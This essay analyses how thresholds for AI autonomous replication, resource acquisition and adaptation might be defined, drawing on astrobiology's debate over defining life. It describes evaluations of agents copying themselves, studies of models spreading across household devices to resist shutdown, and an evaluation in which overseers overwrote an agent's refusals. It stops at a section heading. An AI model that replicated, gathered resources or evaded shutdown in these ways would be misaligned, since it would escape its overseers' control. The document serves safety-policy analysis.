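# Setting thresholds for autonomous replication in AI: lessons from the debate over defining life

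## What an AI replication threshold is and why definitions of life bear on it

An AI replication threshold is a level of capability that a developer or government names in advance, together with a promise to act once an AI system reaches it. To reach it, a system must be able to copy itself, support itself and adapt to trouble without human help. The people who write such thresholds want a clear point so that nobody has to argue about whether a system has reached it, but that point is hard to define because all three abilities come in degrees.

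Astrobiologists have had a similar problem for decades, because they design instruments to look for life beyond Earth without an agreed theory of what life is. In debating how to define it, they have already found many of the ways a plausible definition can include the wrong things or exclude the right ones. Only some of what they learned applies to AI.

### Models, agents and evaluations

A model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs. Developers usually make models by training them on data rather than writing the rules by hand. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design as layers of simple processing nodes joined by connections of different strengths. Training adjusts these strengths, called weights. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone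 to download, so copies of these "open-weight" models are easy to get.

A model that only produces text needs a scaffold, which is software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. The model and scaffold together make an agent. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, built four agents that worked the same way. The scaffold sent the model a goal and a list of possible actions, and the model wrote out its reasoning and then its next action. The scaffold carried out that action, such as running a command or operating a web browser, added the result to the text and sent everything back to the model. This cycle repeated until the task ended. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reserves the word "agent" for an AI that can plan, adapt over many uncertain steps and act on its surroundings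 with little or no human oversight.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something harmful, regardless of whether it is inclined to. Kinniment and colleagues used models whose training made them refuse some requests, and in one run an agent refused ten times. Each time, a human overseer replaced the refusal with a sentence of agreement and let the run continue. A refusal is evidence about inclination, and someone who stole the weights could retrain the model to stop refusing. The results describe only the four agents tested. A better scaffold or further training could make a more capable agent from the same model, so a failed test does not establish the limit of what the model can do.

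### Autonomous replication and adaptation

The same paper introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" (ARA) for the three abilities that replication thresholds are about.

- **Replication:** the system installs its own weights and scaffold on new machines.
- **Resource acquisition:** it makes money, through freelance work or crime for instance, and turns money or other resources into more computing power.
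- **Adaptation:** it recognises that a strategy is failing and adopts another, and it makes improvements to itself.

Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left escape out of their threshold, so a system can meet it without being able to steal its own weights or get free of its developer. They wanted a threshold that would still bound the risk after a leak or theft, when the weights are already outside the developer's control and the only question is whether the system could keep itself going.

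The parts depend on one another. An agent that copies itself onto rented machines but earns nothing will be shut down when it can't pay its bills, and one that earns money but runs in a single place can be switched off there. If it couldn't adapt, either agent would last only until some website or payment service changed its rules. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) arranges much the same abilities into levels. At the third level, an agent treats every machine as disposable and survives as a lineage of instances. At the fourth and highest, it also covers its own costs and rewrites its strategies and code as conditions change.

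One reason to worry about autonomous replication more than other AI capabilities is that a developer can ordinarily stop a model by shutting down the servers it runs on, but a spreading population of copies has no single set of servers to shut down. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, studied whether small models could spread across cheap internet-connected devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters (the learned numbers, mostly weights, whose count measures a model's size) got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the steps of replication separately but made mistakes when they had to combine them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in a simplified test, and Zhou and Freeman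 expected small models to be able to do the same by the end of 2026. They thought such a replicator would be hard to shut down but would spread slowly, taking days to double in number.

A doubling time that seems slow can still produce a large population within weeks. If the number of copies doubled every three days, for example, one copy would become about a thousand in a month, unchecked. The population would grow by roughly 26 per cent a day, so defenders would have to remove more than a fifth of all running copies every day to make the number fall. *Self-Sovereign Agent* states more generally that persistence becomes practical once an agent makes copies faster than others take them down. The outcome depends on the defenders as much as on the agent, which makes it hard to judge the danger by examining the agent alone.

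Replication could also make a model's risk harder to predict. Developers judge that risk largely by testing the model for a limited time. Kinniment and colleagues argue that once copies can multiply outside human control, the assessor has to consider what the system might accomplish with years of running time and thousands or millions of copies. Those copies could spend what they earn on further copies, build themselves better scaffolds or perhaps train more capable successors, and no test of a single agent comes close to covering these possibilities.

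### Why people want a bright line

A threshold is the condition in what Bengio and colleagues call an "if-then commitment", a rule that ties a specified action to a condition fixed beforehand. They count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, typically of this form. Such a commitment is only as good as people's ability to tell when the condition holds. This is why people want a bright line, a threshold written so that whether it has been crossed is a yes-or-no question with little room for judgement. Campaigners who call for "red lines" on AI want governments to set thresholds of this kind.

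The speed at which replicating systems can multiply strengthens the case against a sliding scale. If a system doubled every three days, as in the illustration, it would grow about twenty-five-fold during two weeks of argument over whether it "really" replicates. The company making the argument may also have to delay a product if the answer is yes, and a sliding scale gives it many points at which to say that the system falls short.

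The capability for ARA comes in degrees. Under the original definition, a system is capable of ARA "to the extent that" it can do everything on the list, yet the phrase "the ARA threshold" appears a few lines later. Small models that manage most of the steps but fail to carry out the full sequence are a real intermediate case. Anyone who sets a sharp threshold has to choose where to put it, and that choice can't be justified by the facts alone.

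### The same difficulty in the search for life

Every search for life on another planet relies on some definition of life, even if its designers never write one down. Cleland and Chyba (2002), in *Defining ‘Life’*, make this point with NASA's two Viking landers, which searched for life on Mars in 1976. The landers' biology experiments looked for signs of microbial metabolism. The head of the biology team thought the data from one experiment would, on their own, almost certainly have passed as presumptive evidence of life. But another instrument found no organic molecules in the soil, which strongly influenced the scientists who rejected the biological interpretation. That instrument was not meant to detect life, but scientists used it that way in practice, and so introduced a second definition, under which life is made of organic matter that the instrument can detect. By later estimates,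 it could have missed as many as a million bacterial cells in a gram of soil.

The best-known attempt at an explicit definition of life is the NASA working definition, "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution". The biochemist Gerald Joyce described its informal origins to Mullen (2013) in *Forming a Definition for Life*. Around 1992, the manager of NASA's exobiology programme asked an advisory panel of twelve scientists for a plan for the field's future direction. The panel members noticed that they kept talking about finding and making life, and asked themselves what life was. They decided that a rigorous definition was not possible, but in sessions and over dinner they worked out a wording that would at least indicate what they meant. Joyce thinks he suggested "self-sustaining chemical system". The plan was an internal document, and the definition became famous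 because Joyce cited it in his foreword to a 1994 collection of papers on the origin of life.

Nobody voted on the "NASA definition" of life. According to the abstract of *The Origin, Extension, and Future of the "NASA Definition" of Life*, posted by Cowing (2026), the foreword contained four sentences about it, and the only later defence is an online interview with Joyce. NASA's *Life on Other Planets* describes the definition as non-binding and says the agency does not use it to design missions or research projects.

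### The NASA definition beside ARA

Set next to the three parts of ARA, the clauses of the NASA working definition match up only roughly, and the mismatches are instructive.

"Self-sustaining" is the nearest thing to resource acquisition, but people close to the definition explain the word differently. Benner (2010), in *Q&A*, reports the panelists' answer to the objection that living things have to eat, which is that life may take in food as long as no intelligent keeper has to provide it. That is close to what ARA requires of a system, which must find its own money and computing power. Joyce, in the interview with Mullen, takes the word to mean that the system must contain all the information it needs to evolve. A virus does not qualify on its own because it evolves only in the context of its host cell. An AI agent that paid for its own computing power but downloaded its weights from a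 public website each time it made a copy might pass Benner's test but have trouble with Joyce's.

The term "Darwinian evolution" in NASA's definition of life covers two parts of ARA, replication and adaptation. The definition never mentions copying, but Joyce points out that Darwinian evolution requires it, along with variation that offspring inherit. Adaptation then comes from selection over generations. ARA lists replication and adaptation separately, and a single agent can adapt within one run by dropping a plan that fails. The ARA list does not require copies to vary or compete, so a system could meet every item without evolving in Darwin's sense. *The essence of life* proposes a similar separation within biology, treating being self-sustaining and undergoing Darwinian evolution as distinct aspects of life that a definition should describe separately.

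The words "capable of" raise the same problem in definitions of life and in AI replication thresholds. The panel chose them so that an observer would not have to see a system evolving. Joyce concedes that they leave open how much capability is enough, and contrasts something that evolved for 40 minutes with something that evolved for 40 million years. They also apply to a population, since one animal cannot evolve by itself, whereas evaluators usually test one agent and worry about the population it might produce. The abstract that Cowing posted ends by suggesting that NASA instead recognise life in a system "demonstrating" evolution. For AI, that change would defeat the purpose, because a threshold that waited for a system to replicate in the wild would come too late to prevent it.

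"Chemical" has no counterpart in ARA. The panel discussed life in software, then a new field, but kept to chemistry because, as Joyce puts it, NASA was not expecting to find supercomputers on Mars. *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* (Stepney, 2025) records that whether software could ever be alive is still disputed. A replication threshold does not have to settle that question, because the reasons for worrying about a population of copies are the same either way.

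### Three kinds of definition

Scientists have proposed many definitions of life (one survey that Stepney cites analysed 123) and still disagree about them. The definitions differ in kind as well as in content, and the example of water makes the kinds easy to tell apart.

A list definition names observable features, such as water being wet, odourless, tasteless and thirst-quenching. Cleland and Chyba object that another liquid might share all of these features, and that different people will draw up different lists. A theory-based definition relies on an explanation of why the thing behaves as it does. The standard example is "Water is H2O", which nobody could have given before molecular theory. An operational definition identifies a thing by the result of a stated test or measurement. Benner defines water this way as the substance that freezes at 0°C, boils at 100°C and has a density of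 one gram per cubic centimetre. He remarks that a scientist trying to identify water may find this more useful than the formula.

The first description of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) was a list of capabilities. The tasks used to test AI agents for those capabilities were a step towards an operational definition. Nobody has yet offered a theory of self-sustaining AI that could explain what ARA is, as chemistry explained that water is H2O.

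### Saying what a thing is and deciding when to act

Astrobiologists want to know what something is, while whoever sets a threshold has to decide when somebody must act and is therefore freer to stipulate a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who stipulates that life means "carbon-based reproducing entities". This excludes silicon-based life by fiat, and the argument moves on to cases where the definition conflicts with what people think life is. If a developer stipulates that, say, three unaided generations of copies count as replication, critics can object that three is too many or too few to protect anyone, but not that it misdescribes the nature of replication.

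Whoever sets a threshold has that freedom but cannot wait for the evidence to be settled. Scientists were still publishing on both sides of the debate over the Viking results more than twenty years after the landings, and the delay did little harm. A developer whose system is near the threshold must either release it or hold it back while the evidence is still incomplete, and neither choice is neutral.

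## Choosing the kind of definition: list, theory or test

Anyone writing a threshold first has to decide what kind of definition to use, and scientists who study life have never agreed on that choice. Joyce told Mullen that some want a list of attributes, others a fundamental process, and others physical features they could detect. These correspond roughly to a list definition, a theory-based definition and an operational one. A company drafting a replication threshold will probably want all three: a list that outsiders can read, a reason to think the items on it matter, and a test its staff can run. Much of the dispute among astrobiologists is about whether the list and the test are useful before anyone has a theory.

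### List definitions, crystals and fire

By 1970 the astronomer Carl Sagan had sorted definitions of life into physiological, metabolic, biochemical, genetic and thermodynamic ones. Cleland and Chyba, who cite his catalogue, think that all the definitions proposed so far have problems, often because of counterexamples. Defining life as whatever takes in material, gets energy from it and gives off waste would include fire, and defining it as whatever builds order out of disorder would include a growing crystal. Fire is hard to dismiss because a flame, much like an animal, keeps its shape while new molecules constantly pass through it, a point Machery (2011) takes from the biologist John Maynard Smith in *Why I stopped worrying about the definition of life*.

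One way to exclude fire is to lengthen the list. In 2002 Daniel Koshland proposed seven "pillars" of life, which *What are definitions of life good for?* (Knuuttila and Loettgers, 2017) explains. A living thing has a program, meaning an organisation encoded in its DNA. It improvises, meaning that it changes through mutation and selection. It divides itself into compartments, draws energy from its surroundings and regenerates parts that wear out, such as kidney proteins. It adapts to changes around it, and it keeps its chemical reactions from interfering with one another, which Koshland called seclusion.

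A flame has no program, so a list that requires one excludes it. But each added item can also exclude something that ought to count, as a requirement to reproduce excludes mules. Long lists also tend to collect items that nobody can check. Knuuttila and Loettgers, for example, doubt that anyone could say what improvisation would amount to in a particular thing scientists might find. Part of the trouble is that such lists can mix properties of populations, such as mutation and selection, with properties of single organisms, such as compartments and energy use. Stepney finds the same mixture in many definitions of life.

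Cleland and Chyba argue that dismissing fire as an unimportant exception to a short list, on the grounds that everyone knows it isn't alive, relies on a criterion the list does not contain. If a flame meets the written conditions and a defender of the list still excludes it, the defender is using an unstated criterion, which critics can't examine.

The same move would do more damage in an AI threshold, because a developer may have a commercial reason to say that its system falls outside the threshold, whereas astrobiologists rarely have one to say that something isn't alive. If a threshold required only copying and persistence without human help, it would cover computer worms, programs that have spread themselves from machine to machine since at least the 1980s. The developer could reasonably say that the threshold isn't meant for worms, but should then write down what separates them from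 the systems it is meant for. The difference might be that a worm follows a fixed routine and stops spreading once people close the security gap it uses. If the developer leaves the difference unwritten, it can later use the same unstated criterion to exempt its own product.

Machery also notes that two scientists who disagree about the theory of life can argue from the case of the flame only because they share the everyday concept of life, under which a flame isn't alive. There is no everyday concept of an autonomous replicator, so people have no settled intuition about whether an agent that copies itself but can't pay for its servers "really" replicates. Anyone testing a draft threshold against odd cases therefore needs another way to judge them. The obvious one is to ask whether the case is dangerous enough to justify the action the threshold would trigger. An ordinary computer worm wouldn't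 justify withholding a new AI model from release, because that wouldn't stop the worm.

### The argument from water

Cleland and Chyba think more careful wording would do little to fix the lists, because a definition analyses a concept that people already have. Ideally, it gives a set of conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. The usual example is "bachelor", defined as an unmarried human male. Even this is vague. A two-year-old boy meets all three conditions, so one has to add "adult" and then decide how old an adult is. The vagueness does little harm, because "bachelor" is a category only by human convention and bachelors have no hidden nature to discover. People can also avoid vagueness by stipulating a definition. Geometers, for example, define a triangle as a plane figure enclosed by three straight lines, even though the things people call triangles never have perfectly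 straight sides.

Water is different because it is what philosophers call a natural kind, a category whose membership depends on nature rather than convention. Something can have all the features by which people recognise a natural kind and still not belong to it. In the seventeenth century people argued over whether bats were birds, and bats did look more like birds than like rodents. The word "jade" covered two different minerals until chemists and microscopists told them apart. In a conference debate published as *What is Life* (2006), Cleland gave the example of the alchemists, who thought the power to dissolve things was the important feature of water and so called nitric acid *aqua fortis*, or "strong water".

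Analysing the meaning of the word "water" could not have corrected the alchemists' mistakes about it. "Water is H2O" began as a conjecture within a new theory of chemistry, and experiments could have refuted it. It gained the precision of a stipulation only after it had succeeded. Cleland and Chyba conclude that people trying to define life today are like people who tried to define water before molecular theory. They will keep disagreeing about which features are essential until biology has a general theory of living systems. The best ways to work towards one would be to make candidate living systems in a laboratory or to find life that arose independently of Earth's. They also concede that nobody can be certain such a theory is possible. If life is not a natural kind, its definition will always be a matter of linguistic choice.

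Even the water example is less tidy than it looks. In her comment on Benner (2021), in *Universal Theory of Life, a debate*, Cleland observes that water expands when it freezes, but a single H2O molecule does not. Even the purest water also contains charged fragments of molecules, and clusters that account for some of its familiar behaviour. Chemistry gives a deep explanation of why the water in lakes and bottles behaves as it does, given that it is mostly H2O, but it does not give necessary and sufficient conditions for being water. This is the most successful example in the debate, so a theory of self-sustaining AI may not supply a bright line either.

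### Searching with the wrong definition

In the 2006 debate Cleland also warned that a definition of life can reveal only what people currently believe about life, so a search built on one tends to entrench those beliefs and may make unfamiliar life harder to recognise. All the life anyone has studied descends from a single common ancestor, so it is only one sample, and possibly an unusual one. *Defining Lyfe in the Universe* compares a search guided by the NASA working definition to a game of darts in which the player aims only at the bullseye, a tiny area that isn't even the highest-scoring part of the board. The paper's alternative is still a list, but a more general one. As Stepney reports, it proposes a broader category called "lyfe", which requires four processes: using up free energy, self-amplifying chemistry, keeping a stable internal state, and learning.

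Some astrobiologists would rather have no definition of life and trust themselves to recognize it when they see it. *Searching for Life, Mindful of Lyfe's Possibilities* answers them with the history of infectious disease. For centuries people blamed the symptoms of microbial infections on bad air. Microbes were all around them, but nobody identified microbes as the cause until the nineteenth century, when scientists had developed the cell theory of life and the germ theory of disease.

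Knuuttila and Loettgers complain that Cleland's demand for a theory leaves researchers in a double bind, because they shouldn't define life without a theory but can't trust any theory when they have only one example to base it on. *Life's Mechanism* replies that theories usually start from little evidence and improve as people test them. Darwin and Wallace had only life on Earth to study, and natural selection has held up well since. Cleland's advice is also less paralysing than her critics suggest. She recommends searching for life with tentative criteria and paying particular attention to anomalies, meaning things that resemble known life but are neither clearly living nor clearly non-living.

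That advice applies quite well to AI. The original list for ARA was based on experience with one kind of system, a language model in a scaffold, and one imagined way for it to sustain itself, by earning money and spending it on computing power. If a developer had written "rents servers" into its threshold, a system that spread through household devices, as Zhou and Freeman imagined, would never have reached it. Evaluators who follow Cleland would treat their list as provisional and record behaviour that looks like replication but fits none of the items.

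The single-sample problem is milder for AI, though. Developers release new kinds of system every few months, and researchers can build others specifically to study them. Astrobiologists can't create a second biosphere to study, although Knuuttila and Loettgers think that synthetic biology and artificial life already partly make up for this.

### Benner's definition-theory

Benner agrees that a definition has value only within a theory that gives its terms meaning, but concludes from this that the NASA working definition already contains a theory. The definition excludes the living beings of pure energy that science-fiction writers have imagined. Benner says we would change it at once if such beings turned up and talked to us, and that we don't change it now because we don't believe they could exist. The definition therefore reflects what its users think is possible. He also considers a future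 in which parents choose their children's genes. Humans would then begin to escape Darwinian evolution, and they would no longer qualify as life under the definition, read literally. Benner treats this as a reason to start looking for a better theory.

In 2021 Benner developed the idea in more detail. He rejects list definitions as firmly as Cleland does, and calls his alternative a "definition-theory". It starts from the observation that a non-living mixture of organic chemicals turns to tar when energy is added, whereas a living system makes more of itself. Benner claims that organic matter can acquire the properties we value in living things only through a process in which a system replicates, makes errors in replicating, and has those errors reproduced in later copies. Many chemical systems replicate with errors, he says, from crystallisation to combustion, but the errors are rarely copied.

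Someone who defines life with a list can exclude crystals and fire by adding another item, but Benner can explain what they lack and why it matters. His theory also suggests a test. He argues that a genetic molecule in water needs a repeating electric charge along its backbone, so that its sequence can change without changing how the whole molecule behaves. Researchers could use an instrument to look for that structure instead of waiting for evolution to happen.

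Cleland called "definition-theory" an oxymoron at best, because definitions analyse concepts while theories explain the world. In her view, Benner's proposal resembles a definition only in being short, and a theory such as Newton's is larger, with laws and basic concepts. She also noted that people have built systems with reproducible errors on computers. To exclude these, Benner, who holds that life is entirely chemical, would have to add the word "chemical" and then explain which chemical mechanisms qualify and why. She suggested that he has, at most, a promising but vague preliminary principle for a future theory.

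She is probably right about the label. But a preliminary principle is very useful to someone who has to act soon, and Benner's observation about hidden theories applies directly to ARA. The three abilities on the list make sense together only if one believes that the danger comes from a growing population of copies outside anyone's control, and that a shortage of money or computing power would otherwise limit that growth. Both beliefs are empirical and could be wrong. If a developer writes them beside the threshold, other people can check them.

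### Whether to keep the word at all

Spacek went further than either of them, in posts with titles such as "Why the term 'life' is useless in astrobiology". Cleland (2022) returned to the example of water in her reply, *Why the term ‘life’ is important to research in astrobiology*. Chemical theory exists to explain the water we observe, so discarding the everyday concept and keeping only the theoretical one assumes that the theory will never need revision. Chemists came fairly close to revising it when they discovered isotopes, which are forms of an element with different atomic masses. The difference in mass hardly affects the chemical reactions of most elements, but it does affect those of hydrogen. "Heavy water", made with a heavier form of hydrogen, behaves differently from ordinary water and can be harmful to drink in large quantities.

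Knuuttila and Loettgers use an example from physics that shows how a term can outlast the theory behind it. In classical mechanics the kinetic energy of a body with mass *m* and speed *v* is ½*mv*². In relativity it is (1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²) − 1)*mc*², where *c* is the speed of light. The two formulas nearly agree at low speeds and differ greatly near the speed of light. Physicists could replace one with the other and still be talking about the same thing, because the description "energy due to motion" did not depend on either formula.

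A company's policy needs to state in plain words what its tasks are supposed to detect. If the threshold is only a score on a particular set of tasks, a system that scores below it has by definition not reached the threshold, however well it copies and supports itself elsewhere. If the policy also states what the tasks are for, people can point out that the tasks have missed it and change them.

### Machery's dilemma and the replies to it

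Machery thinks that defining life is impossible if "life" means the everyday concept and pointless if it means a scientific one.

He argues that nobody can define the everyday concept. Philosophers have tried and failed for two thousand years to define goodness or knowledge, and attempts to define ordinary concepts such as painting have gone no better. Experiments also count against the idea that people carry definitions in their heads. If "murder" meant "kill intentionally" plus some further conditions, people should take longer to process "murder" than "kill", but psychologists found no difference in speed. People also classify typical members of a category faster and more reliably than unusual ones, which is hard to explain if they are checking a list of necessary conditions. Psychologists have several rival theories of concepts, and people don't sort things by a fixed set of conditions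 in any of the main ones. A definition could still fit most people's judgements if it left out the awkward ones, but there would be many such definitions and no good reason to prefer any of them.

Life could perhaps be defined as a scientific concept, but Machery expects several fields to produce several definitions. Researchers who study the origin of life want a permissive definition, because they work on things simpler than any cell. Researchers in artificial life should want a strict one, since critics would dismiss a program that met only a weak standard. A definition that mentions evolution suits chemists who can watch molecules evolve in a laboratory, but it is hard to apply on a short lander mission. Combining the definitions only adds another, with no better claim than the rest. If something must satisfy all of them, the combined definition may cover only the obvious cases. If it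 need satisfy only one, the combined definition is looser than any field wanted.

Each company with a safety framework could define replication in its own way, and a regulator could combine those definitions in either of two ways. It could apply a rule only when a system met every company's definition, but then the company with the most demanding definition could keep the rule from applying. It could instead apply the rule when a system met any one of the definitions, which would leave the decision to the most cautious company.

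Several people have replied that scientists are not doing what Machery accuses them of. In 2016 the philosopher Kelly Smith called this outlook "definitional pessimism" and objected that philosophers themselves dispute the ideal of necessary and sufficient conditions, so biologists have little reason to hold their definitions to it. Parke (2020), in *Dimensions of life definitions*, describes a growing group of pluralists who accept that different lines of research can use different, even conflicting, definitions. She thinks most so-called definitions of life are working characterisations that guide research in one field. Machery has some sympathy with the idea that each discipline should use the definition that suits its own problems, but he insists that anyone who does this has given up on finding out what life is.

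A developer setting a threshold needs a definition for only one purpose, so it hardly matters if the same wording doesn't serve a biologist or a philosopher of mind. Machery's argument is a strong reason not to expect one true definition of AI replication that will suit everybody, but it doesn't count against a definition written for a stated purpose.

### What working definitions do in research

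Knuuttila and Loettgers distinguish several uses of a definition of life that don't require it to sort the living from the non-living. Some definitions organise a theory around a central idea, such as autonomy or cooperation. Others, including the NASA working definition and Koshland's pillars, give people from different fields a common vocabulary. A chemist and an evolutionary biologist may mean different things by "self-sustaining" and still work together on a project that uses the word. The vagueness is useful because it lets each of them fill in the details.

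The term ARA probably owes some of its success to the same quality, since machine-learning researchers, security specialists and officials can all use it without settling what it covers. That is convenient in a workshop, but it becomes dangerous when a company promises to act once a system can "acquire resources" and nobody has settled whether a free trial of a cloud service counts.

Astronomers who study planets around other stars use a much sparser definition, which Knuuttila and Loettgers call diagnostic. Researchers cannot take samples from these planets, so they look for gases in the atmosphere, assuming only that living things have a metabolism. The astronomer Sara Seager and a colleague argue that all life on Earth gives off gases and that basic chemistry suggests any other biochemistry would too. A gas found this way is only a sign of life, because a planet without life could also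 produce it. According to Knuuttila and Loettgers, Leonardo Bich and Sara Green emphasize operational definitions, meaning ones whose conditions researchers can build, manipulate and test in a laboratory. AI evaluators work more like laboratory researchers than like astronomers, but some of their evidence is diagnostic too. Opening an account or installing a program is a sign that a system might be able to replicate, but many harmless programs can do the same.

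Parke sorts definitions of life by the commitments behind them, and two of her distinctions bear on how to write a threshold. A definition may be functional, like "self-reproduction with variation", which a computer program could satisfy, or it may name materials, such as carbon compounds. Functional wording leaves more room for surprises but gives searchers less idea of what to look for. A definition may also treat life as all-or-nothing or as a matter of degree. The philosopher Christophe Malaterre names five features that a system can have to different extents. Parke points out that a definition with degrees allows for an instrument finding something in transition from non-living to living, a result that a yes-or-no definition tends to hide. AI evaluators could also describe a system by degrees and still promise to act when it reaches a particular point on the scale. Brack (2025), in *Reflections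 on Keywords*, suggests replacing a rigid definition of life with a list of the capabilities it requires, which is the form ARA already has.

### Requirements, designs and mechanisms

Stepney argues that because people make artificial life on purpose, it is reasonable to define it the way engineers specify a product, separating what it must do from how it does it. She uses three levels, each with a rough counterpart in AI replication.

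| Level | Stepney's account of life | Counterpart for AI replication |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements: what the system must achieve | It produces and maintains itself, pursues its own goals and keeps adapting | It keeps itself going and multiplies without human help |
| Design: general processes that would achieve it | Self-repair, storing information, reproduction with inheritance | Copying weights and scaffold, obtaining computing power, replacing plans that fail |
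| Implementation: particular mechanisms | DNA and cell membranes, or programs that copy their own instructions | Running on rented servers, or on household devices |

Many definitions of life mix these levels. Stepney quotes one that combines self-production, which is a requirement, with natural selection, which is only one way of meeting a requirement to adapt. A system that adapted by some other means would fail that definition even though it met the requirement. The ARA list has the same fault to a lesser degree. "Installs its own weights" belongs to the design level, and a system that trained a successor from scratch would spread without doing it.

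The natural way to set a threshold is to state the company's promise in terms of requirements and the tests in terms of implementation. The promise then addresses what people fear, and evaluators measure what they can observe. But if a system can't run itself on the servers that evaluators chose, somebody still has to judge whether it could keep going by other means.

### Whether an AI threshold needs a theory

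Cleland and Chyba's demand for a theory applies to natural kinds, so it matters whether "dangerous autonomous replicator" is one. A serious argument that it is starts from *R*, the average number of further working copies each copy makes before someone shuts it down. If *R* is 0.9, a population of 1,000 shrinks to about 350 after ten generations and 120 after twenty. If *R* is 1.1, it grows to about 2,600 and then 6,700. A small difference in ability can therefore determine whether the population dies out or grows, and the dividing point of one follows from the arithmetic, not from anyone's choice. If that point is a natural boundary, a developer who stipulates a different one could be making the alchemists' mistake of grouping things by what is easy to notice.

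But water is H2O wherever it is, even in high-pressure forms of ice, whereas *R* depends on the price of computing power and the speed of defenders as well as on the AI system. A model's *R* could therefore be above one in March and below it in June without any change to its weights. The terms "dangerous" and "without human help" also refer to people and their interests.

Benner's diagram of hazards sorts synthetic organisms by whether they can evolve, whether they sustain themselves and whether they use the same biochemistry as life on Earth. An organism can be alive without our biochemistry, but humans would then be poor food for it and it would be less of a threat as a pathogen. A category based on danger therefore has to include facts about the potential victims, which a theory of life would leave out.

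So human concerns mostly create the category, as they do with "adult", though it also depends on some facts about population growth. Legislators in many countries set adulthood at eighteen without first settling on a theory of maturity, and a developer may stipulate a replication threshold in the same way. But a stipulation can still be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of defining swans as white birds with long necks. That definition includes storks and egrets but excludes Australia's black swans. A badly stipulated threshold would likewise stop some harmless systems, which hurts the developer, and let some dangerous ones through, which mostly hurts other people.

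A legislator who sets an age limit at eighteen rather than eight is still relying on some knowledge of how judgement develops, and a replication threshold needs similar support. Benner's operational definition of water illustrates why. Water boils at 100°C at sea level, but at about 88°C in La Paz, which is more than 3,600 metres up. Someone who had only the boiling test would conclude that the liquid in La Paz wasn't water, whereas a chemist knows that air pressure affects the result and corrects for it. Evaluators who have no theory of what makes replication succeed can't tell which features of their own test affect the result. If they gave the agent a working account at the start, for example, they can't tell whether that made no difference or spared it the hardest step.

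There is a good case for setting a threshold without waiting for a theory. Cleland and Chyba admit that the theory may never arrive, and Parke reports the biologist Jack Szostak's view that research on the origin of life does perfectly well without a definition. A developer who waits for a theory of self-sustaining AI will have no threshold for the models released in the meantime. Some evidence also needs little theory. If a system completes an end-to-end run under realistic conditions without help, it can replicate under those conditions, whatever the explanation. Theory matters much more when the system fails, or succeeds only at component tasks. Failure at a step counts as rule-out evidence only if the system had no way around that step. Success at separate tasks adds up to replication only if the system can combine them, and Zhou and Freeman's smaller models made mistakes when combining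 tasks.

A threshold therefore needs a more modest theory than the one Cleland and Chyba want for life. Seager's argument about gases is closer to what is needed, since it connects something astronomers can measure to something they care about without explaining what life is. For AI, a similar argument would identify what limits the growth of a population of copies and which tested skills help a system overcome that limit. Evaluators can learn a good deal from a test of earning money if the limit is the cost of computing power, but very little if it is the supply of places to run unnoticed.

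## Defining replication: what counts as a copy

Whoever writes a condition for replication has to decide which parts of the system must be copied and how exactly, whether the copy must run, and whether it must be able to make copies of its own. Replication looks like the easiest of the three abilities in ARA to define, because anyone can check whether a file has arrived on another computer, but a file on a disk does nothing by itself. A mathematician and a physicist worked through several of these choices decades before AI agents existed.

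### Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton

John von Neumann started from a puzzle about machines that make machines. A machine that builds another must apparently contain a complete description of it, plus the equipment to carry that description out. Each generation should then be simpler than the one before, yet organisms plainly have offspring as complicated as themselves. Von Neumann (1948), in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, resolved the conflict with an imaginary machine floating in a reservoir of spare parts. It has four components:

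- **Instructions**, which describe the other three components.
- **A constructor**, which builds whatever machine a set of instructions describes.
- **A copier**, which duplicates any set of instructions without following them.
- **A controller**, which operates the other two in the right order.

The controller first has the constructor build a new constructor, copier and controller. It then has the copier duplicate the instructions, and puts the duplicate inside the new machine. Finally, it separates the new machine from the original and releases it, in von Neumann's phrase, "as an independent entity". The original still has its instructions, so it can repeat the process.

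Von Neumann's machine uses one set of instructions in two ways: it follows them, and it copies them without interpreting them. The instructions therefore don't need to contain a description of themselves, which would need to contain another description, and so on without end. Von Neumann compared the instructions to genes.

His constructor can build anything it has instructions for, which is more than replication needs. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes the judgement that such universality is "absurdly overkill" for that purpose. A threshold shouldn't require it either, since a system that could install only itself could still spread.

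### The parts of an AI system

| Von Neumann's part | Counterpart in an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Instructions | The files that make up the agent: weights, scaffold code and the written prompt that sets its goal |
| Constructor | The running agent, with the software it uses to install programs and load weights |
| Copier | Any ordinary program for copying files |
| Controller | The model's planning, which the scaffold turns into actions, including starting the copy |

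The match is closest for the weights, which have the same double use as von Neumann's instructions. A computer loads them to run the model and copies them as plain data. Copying them is trivial, and nearly all the difficulty lies in getting access to a second machine, installing the right software, fixing whatever breaks and starting the new copy.

Memory fits less well, because an agent collects notes, passwords and accounts as it works, whereas von Neumann's machine passes on its design but nothing it has acquired since. An agent copied that way would have no record of where its money was. Whether this matters depends on what the copy has to do next, so a threshold could require the copy to have whatever it needs to replicate again, without listing memory separately.

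Evaluators must also decide what the surroundings may supply. In lectures from 1949, published in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann and Burks, 1966), von Neumann warned that anyone who chooses spare parts that are too large has "defined the whole problem away". If the reservoir of parts already contained whole organisms, there would be nothing left to explain. Evaluators can make this mistake by preparing the second machine so thoroughly that replication takes a single command. They can also make the opposite mistake of demanding too much self-sufficiency. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, points out that no known organism builds itself from nothing, and that humans need a mate and certain amino acids from their food.

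A reasonable condition would let the surroundings supply computers, electricity and publicly available software, but not a person who answers questions. The separate condition on resources can cover the money for the computers. Von Neumann similarly set aside fuel and energy in his first design.

### Reproduction and exact replication

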